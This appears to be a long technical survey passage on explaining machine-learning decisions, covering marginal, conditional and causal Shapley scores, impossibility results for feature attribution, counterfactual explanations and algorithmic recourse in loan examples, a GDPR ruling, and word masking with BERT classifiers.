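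The lender who looks only at income approves half of all applicants but only 20% of those in district B. For a refused applicant from B, the marginal scores are −0.5 for income and 0 for district, while the conditional scores are −0.35 for income and −0.15 for district. The −0.15 comes from the same gap in approval rates that the journalist found in the log, and the two camps disagree about whether it belongs in an explanation of the model.

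Supporters of conditional scores think it does. Aas and colleagues argue that marginal scores can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. Kumar and colleagues describe Adler and colleagues' related view that a feature has influence if other features carry its information. This view suits cases like redlining, where a lender that never records race can still discriminate by using postcodes.

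Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* using health records from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was zero, but it had a nonzero conditional score because it is correlated with the other features. Including it in the explanation also lowered those features' conditional scores.

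Chen and colleagues think both sides are right, for different purposes. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and they ran an experiment to support each half of this claim.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the population average. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model with coefficients βi and feature averages μi, the marginal score βi(xi − μi) is exactly the change from setting the feature to its average.

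In the second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 of the 1,000 genes, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal score, because a dropped gene can still get conditional credit. However, a biologist could instead fit an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and then use marginal scores. Chen and colleagues tried this too, and found that the model's weights then spread the credit over correlated genes.

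They conclude that being true to the model is best for most explanations. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this preference takes the model out of the context where people use it, which makes it harder to assess the effect on real populations. The lender example illustrates this problem, because a district score of zero is correct even though 80% of applicants from B don't get a loan. But the approval rates show this more clearly than a conditional score of −0.15 does. An auditor interested in both the model and its effects on residents can report a marginal score and the two approval rates.

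Another drawback of conditional scores is that they depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues prove this for duplicated features. Suppose half of all applicants have a high income, half have a guarantor, the two are independent, and the lender requires both. For an approved applicant, income and the guarantor each have a conditional score of 3/8. Now suppose the form asks about the guarantor twice. The score for income rises to 5/12, and the two guarantor entries get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, even though the lender's decisions haven't changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree because one listed a redundant column. Marginal scores stay the same if the model ignores the second guarantor entry.

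### Combinations that cannot occur

Marginal replacement mixes one person's values with another's, so it can produce combinations that no real person could have. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a table whose third column is the product of the first two. Someone with x1 = 2 and x2 = 3 must have x3 = 6, but marginal replacement will combine the 2 and the 3 with another person's x3. The model's outputs for such off-distribution inputs are unreliable, yet they affect the scores. According to Kumar and colleagues, Hooker and Mentch showed that importance measures which shuffle values can be highly misleading because they are so sensitive to how a model extrapolates.

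A dishonest seller can exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate against real applicants but make unbiased predictions on the off-distribution inputs that KernelSHAP, SHAP's general-purpose algorithm, generates, so the resulting explanations look fair. This is a serious problem for a bank auditing a model it has bought, particularly if the seller knows how the bank will audit it.

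One response is to use only plausible inputs, as Frye and colleagues do by training a neural network to fill in the missing values. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scoring methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note the drawback that the explanation then relies on a second model, which also has to be checked.

The other response is to accept the strange inputs. Janzing and colleagues' interventions change only the values entered in the form, which can be an impossible combination, and the output still shows how the model responds to those values.

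Their own example partly supports this reply. If the only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1), then f = x1, f = x2 and f = (x1 + x2)/2 all give the same outputs. A method that uses only plausible inputs must give all three models the same scores, so it cannot show which entry a model uses. Marginal scores can distinguish the models, but only because they use the output at (0, 1), an input that never occurs.

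So the impossible inputs provide useful information as well as noise. How much they matter depends on whether the relationship between the features could break when the model is in use. A low earner from B may one day move to A, or lie about her address, and then it matters which field the model uses. If the lender's own software calculates the third column by multiplying the first two, the model will never receive a wrong product, so its behaviour on wrong products matters little.

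### When one feature causes another

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) reject the separation between the form given to the model and the person it describes. They want scores to measure an input's total effect on the prediction, whereas marginal scores measure only its direct effect. A genetic marker that affects the prediction only through other inputs would get a marginal score of zero.

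One of their examples is a model that predicts bike rentals from season and temperature, but in effect uses only temperature. Suppose it predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree. The average temperature is 12 degrees over the year, 14 in autumn and 5 in winter. On a 13-degree day in any season, the model predicts 100 more rentals than its yearly average. But 13 degrees is slightly cool for autumn and very warm for winter.

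| Scores on a day of 13 degrees | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature | Winter: season | Winter: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Causal | +100 | 0 | −350 | +450 |
| Causal, causes arrive first | +200 | −100 | −700 | +800 |

The marginal scores are the same on both days. In the causal version, setting the season to winter lowers the expected temperature by 7 degrees, so when season is set first, it contributes −700 and temperature then contributes 800. When temperature is set first, it contributes 100 and season contributes nothing. The second row averages the two orders, and the third uses only the order that puts causes before their effects. Heskes and colleagues take this idea from Frye and colleagues.

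Conditional scores would equal those in the second row, since season affects temperature. They are misleading when the model uses the cause instead of the effect. If a model predicts hotel bookings from the season alone, a warm temperature still gets a nonzero conditional score, because it is evidence of summer. Its causal score is zero, because heating the air would not change the season. The causal score for district in the lender's model also depends on the causal graph. For the refused applicant from B, it is −0.15 if living in B lowers people's incomes, and 0 if low earners move to B.

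Putting causes before their effects in the ordering has its own problems. In Janzing and colleagues' example with X2 causing X1, it gives x2 the whole 1/2 and x1 nothing, even though x1 is the only input the model uses. Heskes and colleagues also point out that these scores can change when an analyst adds a causal link with zero strength. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input scores 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second but has no effect on it, the scores change to 0 and 1/2.

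All of these causal scores concern the model's output, whereas a medical researcher may care about the disease itself. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, against the doctor's instructions. Her glucose G depends on her carbohydrate intake C, whether she has diabetes (Y = 1 or 0), and noise U:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U.

In their population, 15% of patients have diabetes and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If G is 135, the equation implies a 66% chance of diabetes for someone with a carbohydrate intake of 60, but only 7% for someone with an intake of 80, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose. Conditional scores therefore tend to be negative for large breakfasts, and a careless reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

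Martin and Haufe fix this by observing the feature of interest and intervening on the others. Feature Xj adds E[Y | Xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)] to a set S. Intervening on someone's glucose breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast scores zero, while glucose still gets a positive score. When they calculated causal Shapley values in the style of Heskes and colleagues, breakfast still got a negative score.

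That negative score is correct for the model, since a good model should lower its estimate when the breakfast field goes up. It is wrong only as a claim about diabetes. Martin and Haufe's scores describe the process that produced the data, not the particular model, so they are an alternative to conditional scores for scientific discovery but not a way to audit a lender.

To compute these scores, the analyst also needs the causal graph and must fit two models for each feature and each set S. The scores may not add up to the prediction. Martin and Haufe's main evidence comes from simulated data. On real measurements of eight proteins, their scores were closer than the usual ones to each protein's own association with the target, but the correct scores are unknown.

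### What a single number leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on a value function v, two features would have only two scores to summarize four values of v. Suppose our applicant has a high income and a guarantor, and the baseline applicant has neither. Under the OR rule, the feature added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Under the AND rule, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/2 under both rules. The scores therefore don't show whether the applicant needs both features or only one, so she can't tell from them whether losing her guarantor would change the decision.

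Marginal scores differ between the OR and AND rules. In the earlier population of 1,000 applicants, income and guarantor score 0.2 each under OR, and 0.4 and 0.5 under AND. But someone who sees only the two scores of 0.2 can't tell that either entry alone would have been enough. Submitting the form once without the guarantor would show this.

Kumar and colleagues found the same loss of information in a model that multiplies its features. If the features are independent and average zero, v is zero for every set of features except the full set, so every feature gets an equal share of the output. With two features, x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 100, the output is 10 and each feature scores 5.

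The sign of a score also doesn't show which way to move a feature. Their example is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so someone with x = 1 gets a score of +2. Her output is already at the maximum, so any change to x would lower it, although she might well take the positive score to mean that raising x further would help.

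Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem. They consider an analyst who looks only at the scores for an input x and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves as feature j varies near its current value, for example that the output rises or that it falls. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

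- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question.
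- The range of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near x with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks can.

SHAP in its marginal form is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input. For any such method and any test that uses only its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

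Here sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case chances of recognising each of the two behaviours. Guessing by coin toss, without using the scores, reaches the same limit.

The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature, whose score is f(x) minus the average of f. The model's behaviour near x determines f(x), but the average also depends on its values far from x. Changing f far from x can therefore produce any score without affecting the local behaviour, so a model that rises near x and one that falls near x can have identical scores.

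This worst-case result doesn't cover linear models, whose behaviour can be inferred from their scores, or yes-or-no entries like the guarantor. It also doesn't cover conditional scores, because they are not linear in the required sense. For example, f = x1 is the sum of x1 and a function of x2 that is always zero, yet x2 gets a conditional score of 1/4. But when features are independent, conditional and marginal scores are equal, so the same failures occur.

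Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the scores are as unreliable for ordinary models as in the worst case. They trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The features in the image tests were single pixels, which few people would choose, so the tabular results are probably more relevant here.

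*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than its input, and an analyst wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random queries would detect such a feature about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and they estimate roughly 20,000 queries for ten features. That would take a lot of compute for a large model but very little for most credit-scoring models.

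### Reporting a score

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six scoring methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreements mean little until someone has checked that the methods score the same output and the same features, with the same baseline and value function, because otherwise the methods measure different things.

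For tables they recommend marginal scores by default, with a discussion of conditional ones where the features have a structural link. They also propose a checklist of ten items that anyone who publishes scores should report. It is only a proposal, and no professional body has adopted it. They illustrate it with a credit-risk model:

| What to report | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted decision trees; probability of default for one applicant |
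| What counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores for display | The 14 columns of the table |
| Baseline or reference population | 1,000 rows of the training data |
| Value function | Marginal |
| How the method chooses sets of features, or its path from the baseline | All sets, using TreeSHAP |
| Which mathematical properties hold | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity, among others |
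| Approximation error and randomness | None, since the calculation is exact |
| Sanity checks | Scores change when the model's parameters are random |
| A measure of faithfulness or stability | Infidelity, an error measure, of 0.012 |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The third and fourth rows are the most important to include in this kind of report. Without them, a reader who learns that x2 scored zero in Janzing and colleagues' example can't tell whether the model ignores x2 or the baseline was (1, 1). A correlation isn't enough for the last row when one column is partly computed from another, as debt-to-income ratio is from income, because marginal replacement will then create applicants whose debts, income and ratio don't match. Anyone who reports causal scores should also include the causal graph, which the checklist doesn't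 list separately, because reversing a single arrow in the example moves half of x1's score to x2.

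## Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant what bank balance would have got her the loan, which she wouldn't know from learning that her balance scored −0.3. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In one of their examples, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got a loan with £45,000. They define the explanation as the values that certain variables had, together with other values for which the model would have returned a different score if all other variables stayed the same. Many changed inputs usually fit this definition, and the ideal one changes as little as possible.

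Beckers's loan example uses the same figures as an earlier one in *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020). The lender requires the applicant's salary plus five times their balance to be at least 225,000. The applicant has a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000, which gives only 200,000.

If she changes only one entry, she needs either a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. Both are counterfactual explanations, but deciding which change is smaller requires a way to compare a rise of 25,000 in salary with a rise of 5,000 in balance.

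### Closest possible worlds

The idea of a nearest alternative comes from philosophy, particularly David Lewis's 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. In Lewis's theory, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in all the closest worlds to ours in which A is true. For example, someone might claim that the lender would have approved the applicant if her balance had been 30,000. In some possible worlds she has 30,000 but has lost her job, and the lender refuses her. Those worlds don't count against the claim, because worlds in which she keeps her job are closer to ours.

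Wachter and colleagues start from an outcome and look for the nearest world that has it, whereas Lewis starts from a supposition and asks what would follow from it. In Lewis's account, a small "miracle" can make the supposition true, and events then follow their usual course. Wachter and colleagues instead overwrite some variables and leave the others unchanged, which they compare to what Pearl calls "mini-surgeries".

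Counterfactual explanations also borrow from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers ask whether a person would still hold a belief if a certain fact were different. A woman may trust a man only because he is a Capricorn. His star sign explains her trust, although it has no bearing on whether he is trustworthy. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation describes what the model's output depends on, even if the model is wrong about the world.

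### The objective and the distance

To find a changed input x′, Wachter and colleagues solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the output they want and d measures the distance from the original input x. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. In practice, they solve for x′, increase λ and solve again until the output is close enough to y′.

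For tables, they suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by the typical spread of its column:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xk − x′k| / MADk.

MADk, the median absolute deviation of column k, is the median distance of its values from their own median. For salaries of 40,000, 50,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 200,000, the median is 60,000 and the distances from it are 20,000, 10,000, 0, 20,000 and 140,000, so the MAD is 20,000. If the top salary were 100,000, the MAD would still be 20,000, but the standard deviation would fall from about 59,000 to 22,000. Measuring pay rises relative to the MAD therefore keeps a few very high salaries from making other applicants' rises look small.

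The choice of distance settles which change the lender would report to the applicant:

| Distance | Salary up 25,000 | Balance up 5,000 | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of money | 25,000 | 5,000 | Balance |
| Percentage of present value | 33% | 20% | Balance |
| MAD of 20,000 for salaries and 10,000 for balances | 1.25 | 0.5 | Balance |
| MAD of 20,000 for salaries and 2,000 for balances | 1.25 | 2.5 | Salary |
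| Number of entries changed | 1 | 1 | Neither |

The third and fourth rows differ only in how much other people's balances vary. So two lenders with the same rule could give the same applicant different explanations because they have different customers.

Adding up absolute changes also tends to concentrate the change in a few entries. In the loan example, the search changes only the entry that can reverse the decision with the smaller scaled change. Squared distances favour many small changes instead. With unscaled squared distances, the nearest approved application raises the salary by about 960 and the balance by about 4,810, which is harder to explain. Dividing by the MAD fails when most applicants give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, because the MAD of that column is then zero, so such entries need a separate rule.

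Suppose the model outputs the applicant's total, all amounts are in thousands, and the MADs are those in the third row. With a penalty of λ = 0.001, the best changed application has a balance of 28,000 and a total of 215,000. With λ = 0.01, the balance is 29,800 and the total 224,000, and with λ = 0.1 they are 29,980 and 224,900. The total gets closer to the threshold of 225,000 as λ grows but never reaches it, so an applicant who followed this advice exactly would be refused again. The lender can avoid this by aiming slightly above the threshold and submitting the changed application to the model to check its validity, meaning that it does change the decision.

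Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. The table gives the answers for two students, with race restricted to the two values in the data.

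| Distance | White student, GPA 3.7, LSAT 48 | Black student, GPA 3.3, LSAT 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, unscaled | GPA −1.6, LSAT 45.9 | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white |
| Squared, scaled by standard deviation | GPA 3.5, LSAT 33.1 | GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4, white |
| Absolute, scaled by MAD | GPA 3.7, LSAT 32.4 | GPA 3.3, LSAT 33.5, white |

Minimizing the first distance produces an impossible negative GPA because that distance counts a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in LSAT score, although GPAs vary much less. Minimizing the last distance changes only the LSAT score and, for the black student, race.

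The results show that the network's prediction for the black student depends on race. But none of the explanations of the same network's predictions for white students in this test mentioned race. As Wachter and colleagues warn, an explanation that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the model's predictions are independent of it.

Their title can also mislead readers, because the applicant never has to see inside the model but the search uses some of its internals. It relies on Adam, an algorithm normally used to train neural networks, which follows the slope of the objective. A plain yes-or-no decision has no useful slope, since it stays constant until it flips. Someone who can only submit applications and read the decisions therefore needs a different search. Karimi and colleagues list several, including one that looks in ever larger spheres around the original input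 and others that use genetic algorithms. None of these searches is certain to find the smallest change, and neither is Adam. It can settle on a change that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

### From the form to the world

According to the explanation, a salary of 100,000 would have been enough with the applicant's present balance of 25,000. But if she saves 30% of any pay rise, a salary of 85,000 would be enough, because the raise would also bring her balance to 28,000. The explanation is correct about changing only the salary on the form, but a real raise would also change her balance unless she needlessly spent the extra savings.

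Karimi and colleagues use this example to criticise earlier work on algorithmic recourse, which studies how a person can reverse an unfavourable decision. That work excluded some changes, such as becoming younger, but it treated the differences between the original input and the nearest counterfactual as a list of things to do. Karimi and colleagues prove that following such a list is guaranteed to produce the counterfactual only if the items on it don't affect other inputs. The guarantee therefore covers the advice to raise her balance but not the advice to raise her salary.

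Ignoring these effects made the salary advice too demanding here, and in other cases it can make advice useless. In one of their examples, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude. If the air gets about 1°C colder with every 100 metres, the predicted yield may not improve. The loan advice could fail in the same way if the only job that pays 100,000 is in another city and moving there costs the applicant 7,500. Her total would be 100,000 + 5 × 17,500 = 187,500, which is lower than before she moved.

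Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of inputs:

minimise cost(A), subject to f(x(A)) ≠ f(x).

Here A is a set of interventions such as do(salary = 85,000), and x(A) is the input that would result. Calculating x(A) takes three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

The search for the nearest counterfactual has to include the consequences of each action from the start, because they can alter which change is smallest. If we measure effort by percentage change, a search over inputs selects raising the balance, which takes a 20% increase, compared with 33% for the salary. A search over actions selects raising the salary, because that takes only 13% once its consequences are counted. Percentage change is a poor measure of effort, though, and a realistic measure would have to reflect how hard it is for this particular person to earn more or spend less.

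The method assumes that the analyst knows all the equations exactly, that no hidden confounders affect the inputs, and that both the equations and the lender's rule will still hold when the applicant acts. The observed values must also determine the noise terms uniquely. Small errors in these strong assumptions can matter. If she actually saves only 20% of any rise, a salary of 85,000 gives her a balance of 27,000 and a total of 220,000, and the lender refuses her again. A hidden confounder could easily cause such an error. If people with rich parents have both better jobs and larger balances, comparing applicants would overstate how much a pay rise adds to savings.

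The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also cites a later method that needs only the causal graph, which shows which inputs affect which, but the actions it finds work with high probability rather than certainty.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because they thought that accurate ones are hard to build and even harder to explain to the public, and that many uses of an explanation don't need them. One such use is checking for mistakes in the data. If the lender recorded a balance of 25,000 when the applicant really had 30,000, correcting the entry doesn't affect her salary, so changing that one field is the right calculation. The same applies to contesting a decision because the model used something it shouldn't have. But they also wanted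 to help people get a different decision in future, and there the criticism by Karimi and colleagues seems right. A lender without a causal model can still give useful information by saying "we would have approved this form", as long as it doesn't present the changed form as advice.

### Several answers at once

If the MAD of salaries is exactly five times that of balances, raising the salary by 25,000 and raising the balance by 5,000 are equally large changes. Every mixture of the two that reaches the threshold is also the same size, so there are infinitely many nearest answers. Exact ties like this are rare with amounts of money but common when the distance is the number of entries changed.

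Even when there is only one nearest counterfactual, it may not help the person who receives it. It might require changing an entry that is correct and that she can't alter, when a slightly larger change to another entry would have been easy for her. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and suggest that the local solutions found from their random starts could supply these.

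DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, makes variety part of the objective. It searches for k changed inputs together, and rewards the set for reaching the desired output, for staying near the original and for being spread out. To measure the spread, it builds a table whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them), and takes the determinant. For two counterfactuals at distance D from each other, this is

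1 − 1/(1 + D)².

The measure is 0 if the two are identical and 0.75 if the distance D between them is 1, and it approaches 1 as D grows. The analyst has to choose how much weight to give variety, since a more varied set usually contains larger changes.

A good set for the loan applicant might have three members: a salary of 100,000, a balance of 30,000, and a salary of 85,000 with a balance of 28,000. She would reach the third by getting a modest raise and saving as usual. A search that measures distance by adding up the changes in money would never pick it as the nearest, because it changes the two entries by a total of 13,000, while changing the balance alone would take only 5,000.

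When many counterfactuals are valid, whoever presents them can choose which ones to show. A lender that prefers not to discuss race can generate twenty true counterfactuals and show the applicant only the three that don't mention it.

### Near or plausible

A changed input can be very near the original and still be unlike anything the model will receive in use. Images are the clearest case. Researchers have long known how to alter a picture so slightly that people barely notice, yet an image classifier assigns it to a completely different class. Wachter and colleagues point out that these "adversarial perturbations" are counterfactuals, since they are found by minimising the distance from the original input while requiring a different output. They think the altered pictures lie just outside the space of real images, and conclude that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to be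 possible as to be close.

Many later methods therefore require x′ to be plausible. Some allow only inputs in regions where the training data are dense, and the strictest allow only inputs that occur in the training data.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) expected plausible counterfactuals to be more helpful to people, and tested this with an online game in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. Each player kept a zoo of aliens and chose how many leaves of five plants to feed them, from zero to six of each. A decision tree, a model made of if-then rules, determined how fast the pack grew. The tree was based on data that followed a rule the players didn't know. Growth increased with plant 2, but only if the aliens also got one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

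The game had 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw their last two choices and, for each, a counterfactual choice that would have produced a better result. The "closest" group saw the better choice nearest to their own, and the "plausible" group saw one from the training data. Of the 100 people recruited in November 2021, the analysis included 74 who passed attention checks, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

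The closest group did better at feeding their aliens. The difference emerged gradually and was statistically significant only in the last two rounds, though by the final round it was large, at 1.1 standard deviations. The groups didn't differ significantly in how quickly they decided, how useful they found the feedback, or how well they could say afterwards which plants mattered. The closest group classified 2.9 of the five plants correctly on average and the plausible group 3.2, where guessing would give 2.5.

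Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes are easier to take in, and that players with no idea of what aliens eat couldn't benefit from realistic examples. The game also favoured the closest group because the tree's predictions determined how the pack grew, so a counterfactual that exploited a mistake in the tree would still have fed the aliens. A doctor who follows a model's counterfactual has no such protection, because the model's predictions don't determine what happens to the patient. The experiment is good evidence that restricting counterfactuals to real cases makes them less helpful to learners, but it can't show how much the restriction would help where mistakes in the model matter.

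### Every closest answer

Lewis's theory refers to all the closest worlds, whereas most explanation software returns only one. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) build an explanation that covers every closest input, measuring distance by the number of entries that differ.

Their small example can be restated as another loan rule. A lender approves anyone who offers collateral, and anyone who has both a high income and a guarantor. The applicant has only the high income. Adding either a guarantor or collateral changes a single entry in her application and gets it approved, so the full explanation is "a guarantor or collateral".

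This distance ignores the size of a change. In the salary example, every salary of 100,000 or more is equally near, as is every balance of 30,000 or more, so a complete list would be endless unless it described ranges. Models made of decision trees make this easier because they divide each column into a finite number of intervals and treat all values within an interval alike.

Even so, there can be many closest answers. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list them for 3,755 predictions by XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, on 21 tabular datasets. In 428 cases, their program didn't finish within five minutes. In the others, it found between 1 and 17,697 closest answers. The median was 19, which is already more alternatives than most applicants would want to read.

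They therefore also propose a kind of explanation that is easier to compute. It specifies which entries to change and which to keep, so that the decision is guaranteed to be different whatever happens to the rest. For the applicant with the high income, one such explanation is to add a guarantor and keep the high income, in which case collateral makes no difference. Another is to offer collateral, in which case nothing else matters. The entries that must be kept serve the same purpose as the list of variables nobody may interfere with, which Beckers would attach to each explanation.

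Computing these explanations for the XGBoost models took a median of half a second, and every run finished. Typically one entry had to change and seven had to stay fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues also compared the explanations with three methods that return a single changed input, using the XGBoost models and small neural networks trained on the same data. Growing Spheres is the method that searches in ever larger spheres.

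| Method | XGBoost: answers that changed the decision | XGBoost: mean entries changed | Networks: answers that changed the decision | Networks: mean entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 98.3% | 9.8 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 92.2% | 20.6 | 89.4% | 20.1 |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.1 |

The third row is surprising because Wachter and colleagues chose their distance so that few entries would change, and the tables had only 27 columns on average. One possible reason is that a numerical search often leaves tiny changes in entries that should have stayed the same, which this count treats like any other change. Rounding these changes away and retesting the input might help.

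The formal method doesn't always find the smallest set of changes either. It guarantees that no part of the set would reverse the decision by itself, but a different, smaller set may exist. On the neural networks, DiCE changed fewer entries than the formal method in a fifth of cases.

The guarantee that no smaller change exists comes from translating the model's trees or weights into logical or numerical constraints and solving them. A lender can do this with its own model, but a customer or journalist can only submit applications, and no finite number of queries can rule out a smaller change.

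### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular automated decision. The word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital. They proposed that companies give people counterfactual explanations anyway, and thought these could go beyond what the law required.

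The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer the information she was entitled to, and the court enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice exactly what the company had to provide.

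The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the answer. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that isn't a concise or intelligible explanation. It "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

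That last suggestion nearly describes a counterfactual explanation, but it is an example of how to comply, and the word "could" lets companies comply in other ways. The summary doesn't mention nearest changes, how many alternatives a person should get, or whether she could make the changes. A company could also follow the suggestion by providing a table that shows its decision at several salaries.

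The Court also addressed trade secrets, which companies often cite as a reason for keeping their models private. A company that thinks the information contains protected secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law may not exclude access to such information as a general rule.

A single counterfactual explanation probably doesn't satisfy the main requirement. If the lender says only that a balance of 30,000 would have been enough, the applicant can't tell that it also used her salary, or how. This lender can easily fix that by stating its rule in one sentence and adding both changed applications. A credit agency that uses hundreds of decision trees can't state its rule so briefly, and the press release doesn't specify how much detail it would have to give instead.

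## Writing realistic counterfactual text

A text has no separate entries that an analyst could overwrite one at a time, as on a loan form. *CEval* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024), a benchmark for methods that rewrite texts, discusses a short film review that begins "If you haven't seen this, it's terrible. It is pure trash." The reviewer saw the film about 17 years earlier and is "still screwed up from it". A classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, rates the review as negative with 99.94% confidence. To find out why, an analyst could look for a similar review that the classifier rates as positive.

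There are far too many similar reviews to try them all. This one has 25 words, so with a vocabulary of 30,000 there are about 750,000 ways to replace one word and 270 billion ways to replace two. Most of the results are nonsense, because words depend on their neighbours, and deleting a word often leaves something that isn't a sentence. Changing one fact can also require changing others. Someone who raises a 24-year-old candidate's experience from 2 years to 15 must also change her age and her earlier jobs, or the CV will describe a person who started work at nine. Such a CV never occurs in real data, and neither do some combinations of values in a table.

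Distance is also harder to define for text. A search can raise a salary gradually until the lender approves, but it can't move gradually from "terrible" to "incredible". And if distance is the number of changed words, removing "not" is as small a change as removing "very", even though it can reverse the meaning of the sentence.

### Masking and deleting words

The simplest method is to remove a word and measure how far the model's confidence falls. BERT was trained to predict words hidden behind a special mask symbol, so an analyst can replace "terrible" with that symbol and resubmit the review. Scoring every word this way takes only 26 queries.

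Masking one word at a time can fail for the same reason as with the OR rule. If "terrible" and "trash" are each enough for a negative rating, masking either one alone changes little, so both seem unimportant. Analysts therefore often mask several words, starting with the highest-scoring one, until the label changes. But the more words they mask, the less the input resembles the model's training data.

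Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, did this to the fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier rated as 99.1% likely to be positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" one after another lowered the figure to 97.6%, then 96.4%, then 71.7%. Masking "The" as well raised it to 86.0%, and masking "and", which left only "words", raised it to 94.8%. Deleting the words instead of masking them gave 94.6% for "words" alone. That word alone doesn't seem to express a positive opinion, and most likely the training data didn't determine what the model should output for such an input.

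Masking never changed the label for about 35% of a sample of film reviews, both with BERT and with RoBERTa, a later version of it. For Wikipedia comments classified as toxic or harmless, the figure was 9% with BERT and 86% with RoBERTa, although the two models were about equally accurate. RoBERTa's behaviour is arguably better, because about 91% of the comments in that dataset are harmless, and hiding words in a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. Yet someone who takes sensitivity to masking as a sign of a good explanation would conclude that BERT is much easier to explain.

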